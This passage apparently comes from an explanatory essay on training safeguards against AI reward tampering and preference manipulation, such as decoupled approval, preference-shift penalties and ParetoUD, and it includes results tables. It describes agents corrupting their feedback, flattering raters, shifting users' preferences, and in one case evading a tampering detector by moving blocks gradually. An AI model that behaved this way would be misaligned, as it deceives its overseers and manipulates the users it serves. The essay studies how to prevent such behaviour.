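| What the writer receives | Rating if asked about an honest answer | Rating if asked about a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 7 | 6 |
| Flattering answer | 9 | 8 |

Ordinary training compares the 7 for an honest answer with the 8 for a flattering one, so it favors flattery. With decoupling, both answers are rated under the same mixture of moods. If the assistant flatters with probability *p*, honesty averages 7 + 2*p* and flattery 6 + 2*p*, so honesty leads by a point however often the assistant flatters. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that any influence that adds the same amount to every rating has, on average, no effect on the adjustments that training makes.

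"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" tested its method in REALab, a simulated world where an agent can corrupt its feedback by moving blocks. The agents had to collect apples, and each approval came from a program with access to the long-term value of their actions.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long-horizon training | 78% | 1.0 |
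| Single-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| The same, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Single-step approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| The same, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |

(Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard ways of adjusting a policy. An agent whose feedback nobody could corrupt disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes by accident.)

A short horizon did not fully prevent tampering by the single-step agents without decoupling. They never went looking for the blocks, but they tampered with them whenever they came across them on the way to the apples. A chatbot encounters its rater's mood in every conversation, so a short horizon alone may not stop it from manipulating that mood. The researchers also trained a detector to penalise tampering, but the agent learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time.

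Decoupling would be less effective for chatbots, because a person has to read a hypothetical answer to rate it. Any flattery in that answer then affects the rating, and the 6 in the table becomes an 8. The proof also fails if an answer raises ratings mainly for answers of its own kind, which Uesato and colleagues call a "self-aggrandizing" action. An answer that persuades the novelist that real artists ignore editors would do this. The method is more promising where people can rate a short description instead of a full answer, as when an assistant asks whether it should begin with the chapter's main fault or with a compliment.

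### Penalising the change itself

Side effects remain a problem for every method that only removes an incentive. A penalty on changes in preference can reduce them, because it applies whether or not the change would have earned any reward. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences before anyone deploys it, using a model of users trained on past recommendations and clicks. Training then adds two terms to ordinary engagement:

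r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u_0) + ν₂ r(u_t^natural)

Each term scores the items users chose. The first uses their current preferences, the second their initial ones, and the third the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine the size of the penalty for a departure.

In a simulation, the researchers gave users preferences that moved towards whatever they expected to see, and made some preferences easier to satisfy than others. With equal weights on the three terms, the results over ten steps were as follows:

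| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Single-step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender satisfied users' changed preferences, but its choices would have had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The single-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty worked best with a long horizon, because avoiding a gradual shift also requires planning ahead. It reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not consider a small loss.

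The ranking of the long-horizon recommenders stayed the same when the researchers replaced the true model of the simulated users with one learned from those users' clicks. This matters because nobody has access to a true model of real users. The method still requires an assumption about how preferences produce clicks, and the researchers built the incentive to shift users' preferences into the simulation. "Preferences" here also means whatever drives a choice at the moment, so a passing mood could trigger the penalty if the user model picked it up.

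The penalty also applies to welcome changes. If a novelist learned from the assistant to enjoy tough editing, the assistant would be penalized unless similar writers learned the same without it. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution, but they warn against a system that actively keeps people's preferences static.

### When every possible self has a veto

The most cautious option is to rule out any influence that some version of the person would object to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine such a rule in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, under the name ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π passes only if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could be in,

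U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(inaction)

where U_θ is the expected total when θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, the rule discards any that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good for every θ and better for some.

The rule handles several earlier cases well. It selects inaction for the person whose original and changed selves both prefer it. The converted Bob would be delighted with his conspiracy theories, but the original Bob scores each one 110 points below being left alone, so his veto protects him. The rule also excludes flattery if an honest answer would score higher than a flattering one in every mood.

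The same veto works against Diana. Her tired self scores each nudge 110 points below inaction, and because it also scores the later steps, no later benefit can make up the loss. Any plan that includes a nudge therefore fails, and the only policy left is to leave her on the couch. The energised Diana would score that policy at −100 per step, but her objection has no effect because the rule compares every policy with inaction, so inaction always passes.

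Each additional state a person could be in adds another veto. A good tutor would have to satisfy a possible self who prefers not to know, and an honest editor would have to satisfy one who can't bear criticism. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives of this general kind and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. The veto was supposed to make it unnecessary to decide whose judgement counts, but somebody has to decide that to let the trainer help Diana without letting the recommender convert Bob.

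### The safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | What it changes | Effect on momentary influence | Effect on lasting preference change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training with approval (MONA) | Cuts the link from an answer to later ratings | None, and the overseer becomes a further target | Removes the reward from later ratings, but by-products remain |
| Delayed ratings from real people | Moves the rating to after the consequences | Removes the reward for effects that fade or that the outcome corrects | Still rewards changes that persist, and can reward slow ones |
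| Simulated hindsight (RLHS) | Replaces the person's expectations with a simulated outcome | Removes the reward for false hopes about the outcome | Gives no reward if the simulated person's preferences are fixed, but by-products remain |
| Current reward function | Scores the future by the standards held before the action | Removes the reward, if those standards can be known | Removes the reward from changed standards, but one version resists correction |
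| Counterfactual reward function | Scores by the standards the person would have had under a harmless policy | Removes the reward, if the estimate is sound | Removes the reward from changed standards, but may ignore real improvements |
| Predicted clicks | Replaces real clicks with those of the original user | Removes the reward, if the predictor learned from uninfluenced users | The same, until the predictor learns from influenced users |
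| Frozen reward model | Cuts the link from the current policy to its raters | None, because the scores already contain the influence | Removes the reward until the next round of ratings |
| Path-specific objective | Leaves out reward that passes through the delicate state | Removes the reward, if mood and belief count as delicate | Removes the reward, but by-products remain and the system may serve them |
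| Decoupled approval | Cuts the link from an answer to its own rating | Removes the reward if the influence raises all ratings equally, but not if reading the question is itself the influence | Removes the reward from later ratings, because training is single-step |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Charges for the change itself | Reduces it only if the user model detects it | Reduces it, by-products and welcome changes included |
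| ParetoUD | Gives every possible self a veto | Excludes flattery if honesty scores higher in every mood | Prevents it whenever any possible self would prefer inaction, even if the change is welcome |
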